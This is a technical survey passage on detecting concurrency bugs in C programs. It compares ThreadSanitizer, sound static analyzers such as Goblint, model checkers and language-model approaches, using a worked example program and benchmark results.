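# Language models versus classical static analysis for finding concurrency bugs

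## Concurrency bugs and how a bug finder is scored

A concurrency bug is an error that appears only when parts of a program running at the same time take their steps in certain orders. The same program, given the same input, can run correctly thousands of times and then crash or corrupt its data. For decades programmers have looked for these bugs with static analyzers, which apply fixed rules to code without running it. Since about 2023 researchers have also used large language models. A language model takes code as text and generates a verdict as text, without fixed rules for what makes something a bug. Which approach does better depends heavily on what researchers count as a bug and how they score the reports.

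### Threads, locks and interleavings

*You Don't Know Jack about Shared Variables or Memory Models* (Adve and Boehm, 2012) describes threads as several programs that run at once but share their variables. Typically, every thread can access all of the application's memory. For example, a web server might run one thread per visitor, with every thread updating the same visit counter.

A statement as short as `hits++` takes several steps: the thread reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. If two threads both read 7 before either writes, both write 8 and one visit is lost. An interleaving is one particular order in which the threads take their steps, and only some interleavings lose the visit. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time; any other thread that requests it has to wait. An atomic variable is a lighter alternative that the hardware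 reads or updates in one indivisible step, so threads can use it to signal each other without a lock.

The C program below has one certain bug, two pieces of safe sharing and one possible deadlock.

```c
 1  #include <pthread.h>
 2  #include <stdatomic.h>
 3  #include <stdio.h>
 4  #include <stdlib.h>
 5
 6  struct session { int requests; };
 7  struct session *sess;      /* shared, no lock               */
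 8  int hits;                  /* shared, always with hits_lock */
 9  int buffer[64];            /* handed over through ready     */
10  atomic_int ready;
11  pthread_mutex_t hits_lock = PTHREAD_MUTEX_INITIALIZER;
12  pthread_mutex_t lock_a = PTHREAD_MUTEX_INITIALIZER;
13  pthread_mutex_t lock_b = PTHREAD_MUTEX_INITIALIZER;
14
15  void *serve(void *arg) {
16      if (sess != NULL)
17          sess->requests++;
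18      pthread_mutex_lock(&hits_lock);
19      hits++;
20      pthread_mutex_unlock(&hits_lock);
21      buffer[0] = 42;
22      atomic_store(&ready, 1);
23      pthread_mutex_lock(&lock_a);
24      pthread_mutex_lock(&lock_b);
25      pthread_mutex_unlock(&lock_b);
26      pthread_mutex_unlock(&lock_a);
27      return NULL;
28  }
29
30  void *close_session(void *arg) {
31      pthread_mutex_lock(&hits_lock);
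32      hits++;
33      pthread_mutex_unlock(&hits_lock);
34      free(sess);
35      sess = NULL;
36      if (atomic_load(&ready))
37          printf("%d\n", buffer[0]);
38      pthread_mutex_lock(&lock_b);
39      pthread_mutex_lock(&lock_a);
40      pthread_mutex_unlock(&lock_a);
41      pthread_mutex_unlock(&lock_b);
42      return NULL;
43  }
44
45  int main(void) {
46      pthread_t t1, t2;
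47      sess = calloc(1, sizeof *sess);
48      pthread_create(&t1, NULL, serve, NULL);
49      pthread_create(&t2, NULL, close_session, NULL);
50      pthread_join(t1, NULL);
51      pthread_join(t2, NULL);
52      return 0;
53  }
```

The main function creates a session object for a logged-in user and starts two threads. One serves a request, the other logs the user out. Most of the time this works. It fails under the following interleaving:

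| Step | `serve` | `close_session` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | lines 31–33: adds to `hits` and releases `hits_lock` |
| 2 | line 16: `sess` is not NULL, so go on | |
| 3 | | line 34: frees the session |
| 4 | line 17: writes to the freed session | |

### The kinds of bug

Step 4 is a use-after-free, meaning that the program uses memory it has already released. In concurrent code, the release often happens in another thread, as it does here. By step 4 the memory may hold other data, so the write can crash the program, silently corrupt unrelated data or let an attacker exploit the program.

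The same lines contain an atomicity violation. The programmer meant the check on line 16 and the use on line 17 to happen as one unit, but another thread ran between them. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar bug in the MySQL database. One thread checked that a pointer was not NULL and then printed what it pointed to, but a second thread could set the pointer to NULL between the two steps and crash the server.

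Lines 17 and 34 also form a data race, and here the definition needs more care. It rests on a relation named happens-before, the order that synchronization imposes on events. In the version that Paznikov, Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumentation Optimization for Practical Dynamic Race Detection*, use, event *e₁* happens before event *e₂* if one thread performs *e₁* and later *e₂*, if *e₁* releases a lock that *e₂* afterwards acquires, or if *e₁* creates the thread that performs *e₂*. The relation chains, so whatever happens before *e₁* also happens before *e₂*. In C, an atomic load that returns a value stored by another thread adds a link of the same sort, at least with the default settings used above. Two accesses conflict when different threads touch the same memory and at least one of them writes. Then:

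*data race(e₁, e₂)* = *e₁* and *e₂* conflict, *e₁* does not happen before *e₂*, and *e₂* does not happen before *e₁*.

The counter passes this test because every access to `hits` happens while `hits_lock` is held, so any two accesses have a definite order. The buffer passes without a lock because line 37 runs only if line 36 has loaded a 1, and that load orders the write on line 21 before the read on line 37. In the failing interleaving, nothing similar orders the two threads' uses of the session.

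Code with no data races can still have concurrency bugs. Suppose someone put a lock around line 16, again around line 17, and around lines 34 and 35. Every access would then hold the lock and the data race would be gone, but `close_session` could still run between the check and the use. *XRust* (Xu, Ze and colleagues, 2026) calls this a logical race. Its tool found two new ones in Linux drivers written in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most data races. A 2025 vulnerability in the Rust version of Android's Binder driver, CVE-2025-68260, came from a related mistake, in which one operation released a lock while it was still working through a list that other code relied on the lock to protect.

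In a deadlock, threads wait for one another in a circle and none can continue. If `serve` takes `lock_a` on line 23 just as `close_session` takes `lock_b` on line 38, each waits forever for the lock the other holds. A single thread can also deadlock by asking for a lock it already holds, as happened in 7 of the 31 deadlocks that Lu and colleagues examined.

*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 200 bugs that developers fixed between 2019 and 2023. Atomicity violations made up 50.5%, deadlocks 24.5% and order violations 18%. In an order violation, one thread does something before another thread has finished the step that should come first, such as reading a variable that hasn't been initialized yet. Data races are not a separate category in this count. Lu and colleagues also left them out of their list of bug patterns, because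 a race may be harmless and a program without races may still be wrong. Most tools nevertheless look for data races, partly because a race can be defined without knowing what the programmer intended.

### Why tests rarely expose them

Two threads that take *n* steps each can interleave in (2*n*)! / (*n*!)² ways. For ten steps each, that is 184,756 interleavings, and for twenty, about 138 billion. Real threads take millions of steps, so no test suite can run every interleaving.

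The bugs usually involve only a few memory accesses and threads, though. Lu and colleagues studied 105 of them in MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice and found that about 92% appear reliably once someone forces a certain order on at most four memory accesses. Gong and colleagues found that 98.5% of their kernel bugs need no more than two threads. Ordinary tests often miss these bugs because they leave the order to the operating system, which tends to produce much the same few interleavings every time. In the program above, `serve` starts first and runs only two quick lines before it tries to acquire `hits_lock`, so line 17 will nearly always be done before line 34 begins.

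The usual remedy is to run the program under heavy load or repeat the tests many times. Stress tools have found many ordering bugs in production storage systems, according to the survey *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026), but they provoke overlaps only by chance. In *CHESS*, Musuvathi, Qadeer and Ball (2007) judged the coverage of stress testing inadequate and its results unpredictable, and proposed controlling thread scheduling to search the interleavings systematically. According to lecture notes from MIT's *L16*, one test ran for many months before it failed, but CHESS found the bug in 20 seconds.

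In *Fray*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) present a tool that controls how threads interleave in Java programs. They ran it on 2,664 existing tests from Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava and found 18 bugs, which together could make 371 of those tests fail. Those 371 tests already had the right input and the right check, and lacked only the interleaving that would expose the bug.

Operating systems add further obstacles. Of the 200 bugs that Gong and colleagues studied, 27.5% need a hardware interrupt at the wrong moment, and 45% cannot appear in the virtual machines of Syzbot, the main automated tester for Linux, because they depend on devices or processors that those machines lack. The average concurrency bug stayed in the kernel for 1,258 days, against 765 for kernel bugs in general. The researchers could establish who or what had found 85 of the 200 bugs. People had found about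 two thirds of these by hand, and static analyzers had found none, though this is weak evidence of what analyzers could find if more developers ran them.

### What each kind of tool takes in and gives out

A static analyzer takes in source code, or the compiler's intermediate form of it, and sometimes programmers' notes about which lock protects which variable. It lists suspected bugs, typically as pairs of code locations with the variable and locks involved. Because it doesn't run the program, it can cover code that no test reaches and drivers for hardware the team doesn't own. Paznikov and colleagues note that deciding precisely which accesses can race is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets it right for every program. An analyzer therefore has to miss some races or report some false ones. One that checked only whether a common lock protects both accesses would clear `hits` and flag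 the session, but it would also flag the buffer, which is safe.

A dynamic detector runs a program on given inputs and reports what happened in those runs. The standard one for C and C++ is ThreadSanitizer, which began at Google with Serebryany and Iskhodzhanov's *ThreadSanitizer* (2009) and now ships with the LLVM compilers. The compiler inserts a call before each memory access, so that `g = 5` becomes `__tsan_write(&g); g = 5`, and treats locks and unlocks similarly. During the run, each thread has a vector clock, which is a list with one counter for every thread. *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples* (Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how these clocks are updated. An unlock copies the thread's clock into the lock and advances the thread's own counter. A lock operation merges the lock's clock into the thread's, keeping the larger value for each counter. For each piece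 of memory, the detector also records which threads used it recently and what each thread's own counter was at the time.

In the example program, the clocks, written as (serve, close), start at (1, 0) for `serve` and (0, 1) for `close_session`. On an ordinary run, `serve` uses the session at count 1, then takes and releases `hits_lock`, leaving (1, 0) in the lock. When `close_session` takes the lock on line 31, its clock becomes (1, 1). At line 34 the detector compares the recorded use, count 1, with `serve`'s entry in that clock, also 1. It therefore treats the use as having happened before the free and reports nothing. In the failing interleaving, `close_session` gets the lock first, so its clock still has a 0 for `serve`, and `serve` has a 0 for `close_session`. Whichever thread touches the session second, the comparison fails and ThreadSanitizer prints a report with both code locations.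 It also marks freed memory so that the report can name the thread that freed it, according to a comment in its source file *tsan_rtl_access.cpp*.

So the same program with the same input gives a report on one run and none on the next. Serebryany and Iskhodzhanov make this point with a very similar example. Dynamic detection misses bugs mainly because of timing and because tests never execute some of the code. *TSanv3 Shadow*, a technical note on the tool's internals, describes a smaller gap: the tool stores only four accesses for every eight bytes of memory, so older ones drop out. But false alarms are rare, because each report is based on two accesses that actually took place with nothing to order them. The manual, LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer*, warns of false reports mainly where part of the program was compiled without the inserted calls. It gives a typical slowdown of 5 to 15 times and describes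 an optional feature that inserts small delays at locks and atomic operations to trigger rarer interleavings.

A language model is given some code and an instruction about what to look for. *DataRaceBench V1.4.1 and DataRaceBench-ML V0.1* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of small C programs with known answers in a form suited to such models. In a typical prompt, the user tells the model that it is an expert in high-performance computing and asks whether the code has a data race and, if so, which variables, lines and operations cause it. For one program, the expected answer is that the variable `x` on line 9 races with `x` on line 26 and that both are writes. A model's answer may be right, wrong, or right for the wrong reason, and it can change when the user repeats the prompt. Newer systems run the model as an agent, which works in several steps and can search the code and use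 other tools. The agent in *REINS* (2026), for instance, forms a hypothesis about a bug and then steers the thread scheduler toward the interleaving that would confirm it.

### Precision, recall and the two false positive rates

Three numbers recur in nearly every comparison of such tools. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are right. Recall is the share of the existing bugs that the tool reports. With *TP* for correct reports, *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for missed bugs:

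*precision* = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

*recall* = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low unless both are reasonably high. A tool that flags everything has perfect recall, but its poor precision lowers its F1.

Computing recall requires knowing all the bugs. This is possible for a benchmark like the one from Chen and colleagues, where every program is labeled "race" or "no race", but nobody knows how many races the Linux kernel contains. Studies on real code therefore tend to report the number of bugs that developers confirmed and some measure of false alarms, but not recall. Scores also depend on what a benchmark accepts as a correct answer. If the grader checks only the yes-or-no answer, a model that says "yes, there is a race" but names the wrong variable gets full marks.

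The phrase "false positive rate" causes more confusion than any of these, because authors use it for two different quantities. In statistics it means the share of safe items that a tool wrongly flags. In writing about bug finders it often means the share of the tool's reports that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision; "false-alarm share" is a clearer name for that. The gap between the two can be enormous. Take a program with 100,000 pairs of accesses, of which 50 are racy, and a tool that flags 45 of the 50 along with 1% of the safe pairs:

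| | Racy pairs | Safe pairs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 45 | about 1,000 | about 1,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 98,950 | about 98,955 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate, meaning the share of safe pairs that the tool flags, is 1%, but 96% of the 1,045 reports a developer has to read are wrong. Recall is 90%, precision is about 4% and F1 is about 0.08. For even half of the reports to be correct at this recall, the tool could flag no more than 45 of the 99,950 safe pairs, or 0.045%.

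The cause is the base rate: races are so rare among all the pairs that even a small error rate on the safe pairs produces far more false alarms than correct reports. Benchmarks usually remove this effect because they include a good number of buggy programs. On 100 racy and 100 safe pairs, the same tool flags 90 racy pairs and one safe pair, which gives it a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. A high F1 on a balanced benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how many false alarms a tool will raise on a large codebase.

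### Benign races

These calculations only work if we can tell a right report from a wrong one. People disagree about that for data races because some races seem harmless. If `ready` in the example were a plain `int` instead of an atomic one, lines 22 and 36 would race by definition, but a programmer might reason that the flag is either 0 or 1 and that either value is fine. Lu and colleagues gave a flag roughly like this as their example of a benign race.

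In C and C++ that reasoning is unsafe. A compiler may assume that no other thread changes a plain variable, so it may move the write to the buffer after the write to the flag, or read the flag only once. Some processors also reorder the two writes. The second thread could then find the flag set and the buffer still empty. The 2011 standards for both languages gave a program with a data race no defined meaning, which may entitle the compiler to change the code in any way, as the essay *threads in c* (2022) complains. The designers had argued in *Why Undefined Semantics for C++ Data Races?* that C++ could do this where Java could not, because C++ did not have to contain untrusted code. A Mozilla blog post about races in Firefox summarizes Boehm's *How to Miscompile Programs with "Benign" Data Races* (2011) as showing that one can sometimes judge a race harmless from the compiled machine code,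 but almost never from the C or C++ source.

Researchers disagree about whether a race detector should account for benign data races. Milewski (2014), in *benign data races*, argues that it must, although most of the races it finds early in testing are real bugs and sorting out the harmless ones matters only later. Serebryany and Iskhodzhanov gave programmers an annotation that makes ThreadSanitizer treat races on a given address as benign. Candea, Zamfir and Kasikci (2015) described the question as still under vigorous scientific debate.

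The dispute over whether harmless races count as bugs affects a tool's score. Suppose a tool makes 100 reports. Fifty are races that can crash the program, 30 are real races that the developers consider harmless, and 20 describe something that cannot happen. The false-alarm share is 20% by the language standard and 50% by the developers' judgment. Two studies of the same tool on the same code could publish either figure, so readers need to know who decided what counted as a bug before comparing them.

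## The case for analysis that misses no race

Tests and dynamic detectors judge only the interleavings that happen to occur, which are a tiny fraction of those possible. Researchers who build sound analyzers conclude that only a method covering every interleaving can show that a program has no races. "Sound" here means that the analyzer reports every bug of its class, under stated assumptions. (Some papers use the word for a tool that raises no false alarms, which is a different property.)

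The first design criterion in the talk *Static Race Detection for C* (2008) is "Be sound: Complain if there is a race". Holter, Saan and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason in *Sound Static Data Race Verification for C*. Dynamic and heuristic detectors help, but developers still keep having to patch race-related vulnerabilities in released software. Holter and colleagues, who work on Goblint, an open-source analyzer for C, want a compile-time proof of race freedom that developers can repeat whenever the program changes.

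The analyzer constructs such a proof without running the interleavings, by computing a description that includes everything the program could do and usually some things it could not. If the description contains no race, neither does the program, but a race in the description may be real or may come from behavior the program can't produce. Goblint therefore reports either "race-free" or "unknown", and in the second case it lists every pair of accesses that it could not prove race-free.

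### From locks to a list of suspects

Most race analyzers designed to miss no race start from the lockset, the set of locks that a thread certainly holds when it accesses memory. The idea comes from Eraser, a dynamic tool that Savage and colleagues published in 1997. Eraser starts with the set of all locks for each shared variable and, at each access, removes the locks that the current thread does not hold. If the set becomes empty, no single lock protects the variable, and Eraser prints a warning even if the accesses were far apart in time. Eraser therefore depends less on timing than a happens-before detector does, but it still covers only the code that the tests execute. A static analyzer computes locksets for all of the code.

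An analyzer designed to miss no race first works out which threads exist and which memory more than one of them can reach. Global variables are easy to spot, but shared memory reached through pointers is harder to identify. Dacík and Vojnar (2025), in *RacerF*, give an example in which `main` passes the address of its local variable `data` to two threads. One thread stores the address in `x`, the other in `y`, and both increment the value at that address. An analyzer that only compares variable names treats `*x` and `*y` as unrelated and misses the race. To catch it, the analyzer needs a pointer analysis, which computes what each pointer may point to.

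The second step is to compute the lockset at each access. The analyzer follows the code, adding a lock at each lock call and removing it at each unlock. Where two branches meet, it keeps only the locks that the thread holds on both. Pointers complicate this step too, because code often locks whatever `p` points to. Under the rules in *Sound Static Deadlock Analysis for C/Pthreads (Extended Version)* (Kroening, Poetzl and colleagues, 2016), a lock call through a pointer with two possible targets adds neither, and an unlock call through the same pointer removes both. The lockset may then be too small, which can cause a false alarm, but it is never too large, which could hide a race.

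Next the analyzer decides which accesses can run in parallel. Whatever `main` does before it creates any threads cannot race with them, and the same goes for whatever it does after waiting for them all to finish. Finally, the analyzer goes through the pairs of accesses:

Two accesses are a suspected race if they may touch the same memory, at least one of them writes, they are not both atomic, they may run in parallel, and no lock is held during both.

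For the example program with the web session, this gives the following results, if the analyzer counts `free` as a write to the object that it releases:

| Memory | Accesses and locksets | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `hits` | lines 19 and 32, both {`hits_lock`} | cleared |
| `sess`, the pointer | line 47 writes before any thread exists; lines 16 and 17 read with { }; line 35 writes with { } | line 47 cleared; 16 and 17 reported against 35 |
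| the session object | line 17 writes with { }; line 34 frees with { } | reported |
| `buffer[0]` | line 21 writes with { }; line 37 reads with { } | reported, wrongly |
| `ready` | lines 22 and 36, both atomic | cleared |

Unlike ThreadSanitizer, the analyzer finds the freed session without having to observe the one interleaving that crashes. It also reports the buffer, which is a false alarm because line 37 runs only if `ready` is already 1. A lockset doesn't record the values of variables, so the analyzer can't detect this.

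The guarantee also covers only races, which leaves out a large class of concurrency bugs. If the code took a lock separately for checking, using and releasing the session, the analyzer would correctly report no race, but the atomicity violation would remain.

### Covering every interleaving without listing them

Goblint is based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyzer executes the program on descriptions of values rather than actual values. For instance, an integer might be described as "somewhere from 0 to 9", and a pointer as "NULL or the object allocated on line 47". Each statement turns one description into another. The analyzer merges descriptions where branches meet and repeats each loop until the descriptions stop changing. Each step may add possibilities that can't occur in the real program but must not drop any that can, so the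 final result covers every run.

With several threads, there are far too many interleavings to do this for each one. A thread-modular analysis instead handles each thread separately and collects, for each shared variable, all the values that any thread may write to it. It assumes that a read can return any of these values. When the analyzer finds a new value for a variable, it revisits the threads that read that variable, and it continues until the collections stop growing. For two threads of twenty steps each, it analyzes 40 steps, some of them several times, instead of billions of interleavings. Vojdani and Vene (2009), in *Goblint*, used such collections, called global invariants, to avoid an explosion of states, and the early version of their analyzer could handle programs of up to about 25,000 lines.

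In the example program, the collection for `ready` is {0, 1} and the one for `buffer[0]` is {0, 42}. The analyzer can determine that line 36 may load a 1, so line 37 may run. The false alarm arises because the merging that makes the analysis practical also discards the fact that a 1 can only come from line 22, which `serve` reaches after it has filled the buffer.

To prove that an analysis misses no race, Schwarz and Erhard (2025), in *Data Race Detection by Digest-Driven Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)*, describe executions from the viewpoint of one thread. A local trace contains the thread's own past steps and the parts of other threads' pasts that synchronization connects to it. When a thread takes a lock, for example, its trace gains the history of the thread that last released that lock. Steps without such a connection are unordered. Schwarz and Erhard prove that two accesses,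 at least one of them a write, race exactly when either can come immediately after the other. An analyzer can therefore show that a pair does not race by ruling out one of the two orders, often using only a short summary of each thread's history.

### Digests and other kinds of synchronization

Schwarz and Erhard call such a summary a digest. The lockset is one example. Another records only whether the code is running in the main thread before it has created other threads, in the main thread afterwards, or in some other thread. Goblint attaches several kinds of digest to each access. After the analysis, it goes through the pairs and checks for each kind whether the two histories rule out simultaneous access. For locksets, the test is:

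*parallel(S₁, S₂)* = "no" if *S₁* ∩ *S₂* ≠ ∅, and "maybe" otherwise.

For the main-thread digest, the test returns "no" if both accesses come from the main thread, or if either comes from the main thread before it has created any other threads. A "no" from any one test rules out a race between the two accesses. No test returns "yes", because a digest leaves out too much of the history to establish that two accesses can happen at the same time.

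Combining digests proves more programs race-free than using any single one. Schwarz and Erhard switched digests on and off in Goblint and ran it on 794 small race-free programs from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. With locksets and the main-thread digest, Goblint proved 492 of them race-free. With a more detailed record of which thread created which, the number rose to 535, and with a record of which threads had finished, to 681. That is more than five times as many as with locksets alone. With all its digests, Goblint proved 712 race-free. No combination led it to report any of the 235 programs with races as race-free.

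Locks, thread creation and joins are not the only ways to order accesses. In September 2026, Bund, Erhard and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs*, added digests for four patterns that race analyzers had mostly ignored. One is the barrier, a point where threads wait until a fixed number of them have arrived. Suppose the programmer of the example replaced the flag `ready` with a barrier `b` for two threads. `serve` would wait at `b` after line 21, and `close_session` would wait there before it reads the buffer. The new digest records the set *R* of barriers that a thread has reached itself, and for every other thread *t*, the set *O(t)* of barriers that *t* must have reached by now. If only one copy of thread *t* ever runs, then:

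*an access by t with record R cannot run in parallel with an access by another thread with record O if O(t) ⊄ R*.

On line 21, `serve` has not reached any barrier, so *R* is empty. On line 37, `close_session` has passed `b`, which it can do only after `serve` has arrived there too, so *O*(`serve`) = {`b`}. Since {`b`} is not a subset of the empty set, the write must have come first and the pair is safe. Goblint can make this inference for the barrier but still not for the flag.

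The second addition covers `pthread_once`, a function that libraries use to run setup code exactly once, even if several threads call it. Any thread that calls it during the setup must wait until the setup finishes. The digest lists the setups a thread is running and those it can rely on as complete. The analysis rules out a race between two accesses if both belong to the same setup, or if one belongs to a setup that the other thread's digest lists as complete.

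The remaining two patterns involve a lock that one thread holds while it creates another:

```c
/* main thread */                           /* worker thread */
pthread_mutex_lock(&m);                     pthread_mutex_lock(&m);
pthread_create(&t, NULL, worker, NULL);     pthread_mutex_unlock(&m);
g++;                                        use(g);
pthread_mutex_unlock(&m);
```

The worker holds no lock when it uses `g`, so a plain lockset comparison reports a race. However, the worker cannot get past its first line until the main thread releases `m`, which happens after `g++`. In the other pattern, a thread takes `m`, creates a helper and waits for the helper to finish before releasing `m`. Although the helper never takes `m`, the lock protects it against any third thread that does, but not against the thread that created it.

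Bund and colleagues wrote 90 test programs of 20 to 70 lines: 28 for `pthread_once`, 26 for barriers and 18 for each of the lock patterns. They ran their extended Goblint and five other tools on them. In most tests the tool must decide whether the program has a race, and in some it must decide whether an assertion can fail.

| Tool | Buggy programs declared safe | Safe programs declared buggy |
| --- | --- | --- |
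| Goblint, extended | 0 | 0 |
| Ultimate GemCutter | 4 | 0 |
| Dartagnan | 6 | 0 |
| RacerF | 6 | 20 |
| CPAchecker | 13 | 13 |
| ESBMC | 14 | 4 |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote the tests and the features that the tests exercise. They note that Goblint may raise false alarms on other programs with these features. The zeros for GemCutter and Dartagnan also make those tools look better than they are, because they returned "unknown" or an error on every program with a barrier or `pthread_once`. The first column is stronger evidence, because each of the other five tools reported some buggy programs as safe, and all five did so for both lock patterns.

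The additional digests slowed Goblint only a little. On GNU Coreutils programs of 60,000 to 80,000 lines, the digests for barriers and `pthread_once` each added about 4% to its running time, and those for the lock patterns added about 21%. The slowest run took 18 seconds. This experiment measured only speed, since nobody has established which races these programs contain.

### Deadlocks as cycles in a graph

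Locksets can also be used to find deadlocks. The analyzer by Kroening and colleagues builds a lock-order graph with one node for each lock and an edge from one lock to another wherever a thread may acquire the second while holding the first. A cycle in this graph is a possible deadlock. In the example program, line 24 produces an edge from `lock_a` to `lock_b`, and line 39 produces one from `lock_b` back to `lock_a`. These edges form a cycle, and the program can deadlock there. `hits_lock` has no edges because both threads release it before trying to acquire another lock.

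Some cycles are harmless. Suppose both threads acquired `hits_lock` before touching `lock_a` or `lock_b`, and released it only after finishing with both. The cycle would still be in the graph, but only one thread could run that code at a time, so the two could not deadlock there. A lock used this way is called a gate lock. A cycle is also harmless if `main` waits for the first thread to finish before it creates the second. The analyzer therefore discards a cycle if two of its lock operations can never run at the same time, because either both threads certainly hold a common lock or one thread always ends before the other begins.

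The analyzer adds edges based on the locks that a thread *may* hold, but it counts only locks that the thread *must* hold as gate locks. When it can't tell which lock a pointer refers to, it therefore adds extra edges and keeps cycles it might otherwise discard, which leads to extra reports rather than missed deadlocks.

Kroening and colleagues tried this on 715 programs from the Debian Linux distribution, 7.1 million lines in total, which they assumed to be free of deadlocks. The analyzer proved 262 deadlock-free and raised alarms, most likely false, on 105. It ran out of time or memory on the other 348, with limits of 30 minutes and 24 gigabytes per program. It also found the deadlocks the researchers had planted in eight other programs. Gate locks made little difference because most of the programs never hold more than two locks at once. The pointer analysis was the main cause of false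 alarms and took 93% of the running time. When a program keeps its locks in a list or another structure that it allocates as it runs, the analyzer often cannot determine which lock a call refers to. It then has to assume the call could refer to any of them, which adds many edges to the graph.

The definition of deadlock here requires a cycle of at least two edges, so "misses no deadlocks" doesn't cover a thread that tries to reacquire a lock it already holds. It also doesn't cover threads that wait forever for a signal from another thread, because the analyzer handles locks but not condition variables.

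### Model checking

A model checker instead explores the program's possible states one by one, or encodes them as logical constraints for a solver. It can track values exactly, and when it finds a bug, it can output the interleaving that leads there. Deagle, which uses constraint solving, correctly handled a small program that Goblint could not decide. In that program, threads wait for a flag before they read shared data, much like the buffer handover in the example.

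The drawback is the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of threads and the steps they take. Many model checkers therefore limit how often a loop may repeat or how often execution may switch between threads, and they can guarantee nothing beyond those limits. Dacík and Vojnar judge that these techniques still cannot handle large industrial code, even with the more advanced encodings. Holter and colleagues gave five such tools two hours of processor time for each of 18 open-source programs, which averaged 6,664 lines. No tool produced a verdict on any program. Scale was only part of the reason, as many runs failed on an unsupported library function or piece of syntax. Dartagnan, for example, could not handle threads created in a loop.

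### The objection from false alarms

The usual objection to sound analysis is that it produces too many false alarms, and its defenders accept that this is a real problem. Bund and colleagues write that such tools are practical only if the number of false alarms stays manageable, and Holter and colleagues note that most practical race detectors have given up soundness. RacerD, which Meta built for Java, is a well-known example.

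One reply is that a complete list of possible races is more useful than an incomplete one, even if it is longer. Someone who examines every report from a sound analyzer and finds a good reason to dismiss each has shown that the program is race-free, whereas the same review of an unsound tool's reports can't rule out races the tool missed. But programs keep changing, and Holter and colleagues point out that developers would have to repeat the review for later versions, which limits the tool's usefulness if the list is long.

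Another reply is that false alarms come from a limited number of coding patterns, which researchers can identify and teach the analyzer to handle. The rise from locksets alone to 681 proved programs supports this, at least for small programs. To find out which patterns remain, Holter and colleagues traced Goblint's false alarms on real programs back to their causes and distilled them into 20 small test cases. The most common cause is data that threads share in form but not in fact. In a typical case, `main` allocates an array, creates threads in a loop and gives each thread the address of its own element:

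```c
int *results = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    pthread_create(&tids[i], NULL, work, &results[i]);
```

No two threads touch the same array element, so there is no race even without a lock. To prove this, the analyzer must show that an unknown number of threads match the array elements one to one. If it treats the array as a single piece of memory, every thread appears to race with every other. Other causes of false alarms were loops that wait for all threads to finish, counters of running threads, semaphores and thread-local variables. At least one of the seven tools in the study could handle 8 of the 20 test cases.

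Goblint proved only 2 of the 18 whole open-source programs race-free, both of them under 1,000 lines. It finished with warnings on seven, crashed on four and ran out of time or memory on five. This somewhat understates what it achieved, because ThreadSanitizer reported races in at least seven of the programs, and no correct tool could have proved those race-free. Holter and colleagues also ran the tools without tuning, and an expert user might have got better results. Even so, the second reply is still largely unproven for programs of several thousand lines. Holter and colleagues don't consider the goal hopeless, but they do discuss moving to safer languages. They add that even Rust's ownership rules would not cover all of their patterns, since Rust treats an array as a single unit.

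### What "misses nothing" assumes

Every guarantee that an analysis misses no race depends on assumptions about the program. The pointer analysis has to include every possible target of each pointer, which is difficult in C because a program can turn an integer into a pointer or use pointer arithmetic to move from one object into the next. Vojdani and Vene claimed soundness only for a "safe" subset of C. Kroening and colleagues assume that the program has defined behavior under the C standard, and their tool also relies on each call through a function pointer reaching a function of a matching type.

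Somebody also has to write models of assembly code and precompiled libraries, because the analyzer cannot read them. Without a model, the analyzer can assume that an unknown function might do anything, which causes false alarms, or that it does nothing relevant, which can hide races. This affects many ordinary programs. Holter and colleagues started with 46 projects and set aside 17 because of libraries such as OpenSSL and curl, five because they had no `main` function where the analysis could start, and one because of its assembly code.

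Most static analyzers also assume sequential consistency, meaning that all threads' steps take effect in one common order that respects the order within each thread. Processors and compilers don't always preserve this order, but the assumption is safe for most programs because the C standard guarantees that a program with no races under sequential consistency behaves as if it were sequentially consistent on any hardware. The exception is code with weaker atomic operations. If the example program stored and loaded `ready` with C's `memory_order_relaxed` setting, the flag would no longer order the accesses to the buffer, and the report on lines 21 and 37 would be correct. An analyzer that treated atomic flags as synchronization would need to check for such weaker operations.

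The guarantee is weaker for a program that contains a race. C gives such a program no defined meaning, so anything might happen after the first race. Schwarz and Erhard assume that execution simply continues, and they acknowledge that other assumptions could lead to different races later. A report of no races therefore carries the full guarantee, but a list of races may be incomplete until the developers fix the first ones and rerun the analyzer.

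Finally, the proofs cover the method, but the tool that implements it may have bugs. Holter and colleagues tested this by adding races to most of their 20 test cases. Goblint declared two of the racy versions safe, although it had given no wrong answers in that year's SV-COMP. Its developers had fixed both errors by the following year. Deagle declared six of the racy versions safe. Its next version declared four of the 18 open-source programs race-free, including two in which ThreadSanitizer had reported races.

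## The case for static analysis that keeps false alarms low

A sound analyzer's guarantee is of little use unless developers check all its warnings, and many won't. According to *nAdroid* (2018), a paper on finding use-after-free bugs in Android apps, false alarms are often so overwhelming that programmers become unwilling to use a tool. The alternative is to design an analyzer that reports only what is almost certainly a bug, and accept that it will miss others. If developers fix half the bugs on a short list but never open a long one, the short list leads to more fixes, even if the long one contains more bugs.

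Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) make this case in *RacerD*, drawing on their experience at Facebook, now Meta. They started in early 2016 with the opposite aim, to prove programs free of races, and expected a proof of concept to take about two years. Late that year, engineers on Facebook's Android app wanted to move part of its News Feed from one thread to several. They asked for help finding where in many thousands of lines of code this would cause races. The researchers put the proof aside and agreed to build a more modest tool. It had to find races that developers would act on, follow them across method calls, work without annotations showing which lock protects what, and report within 15 minutes of a change to a codebase of millions of lines.

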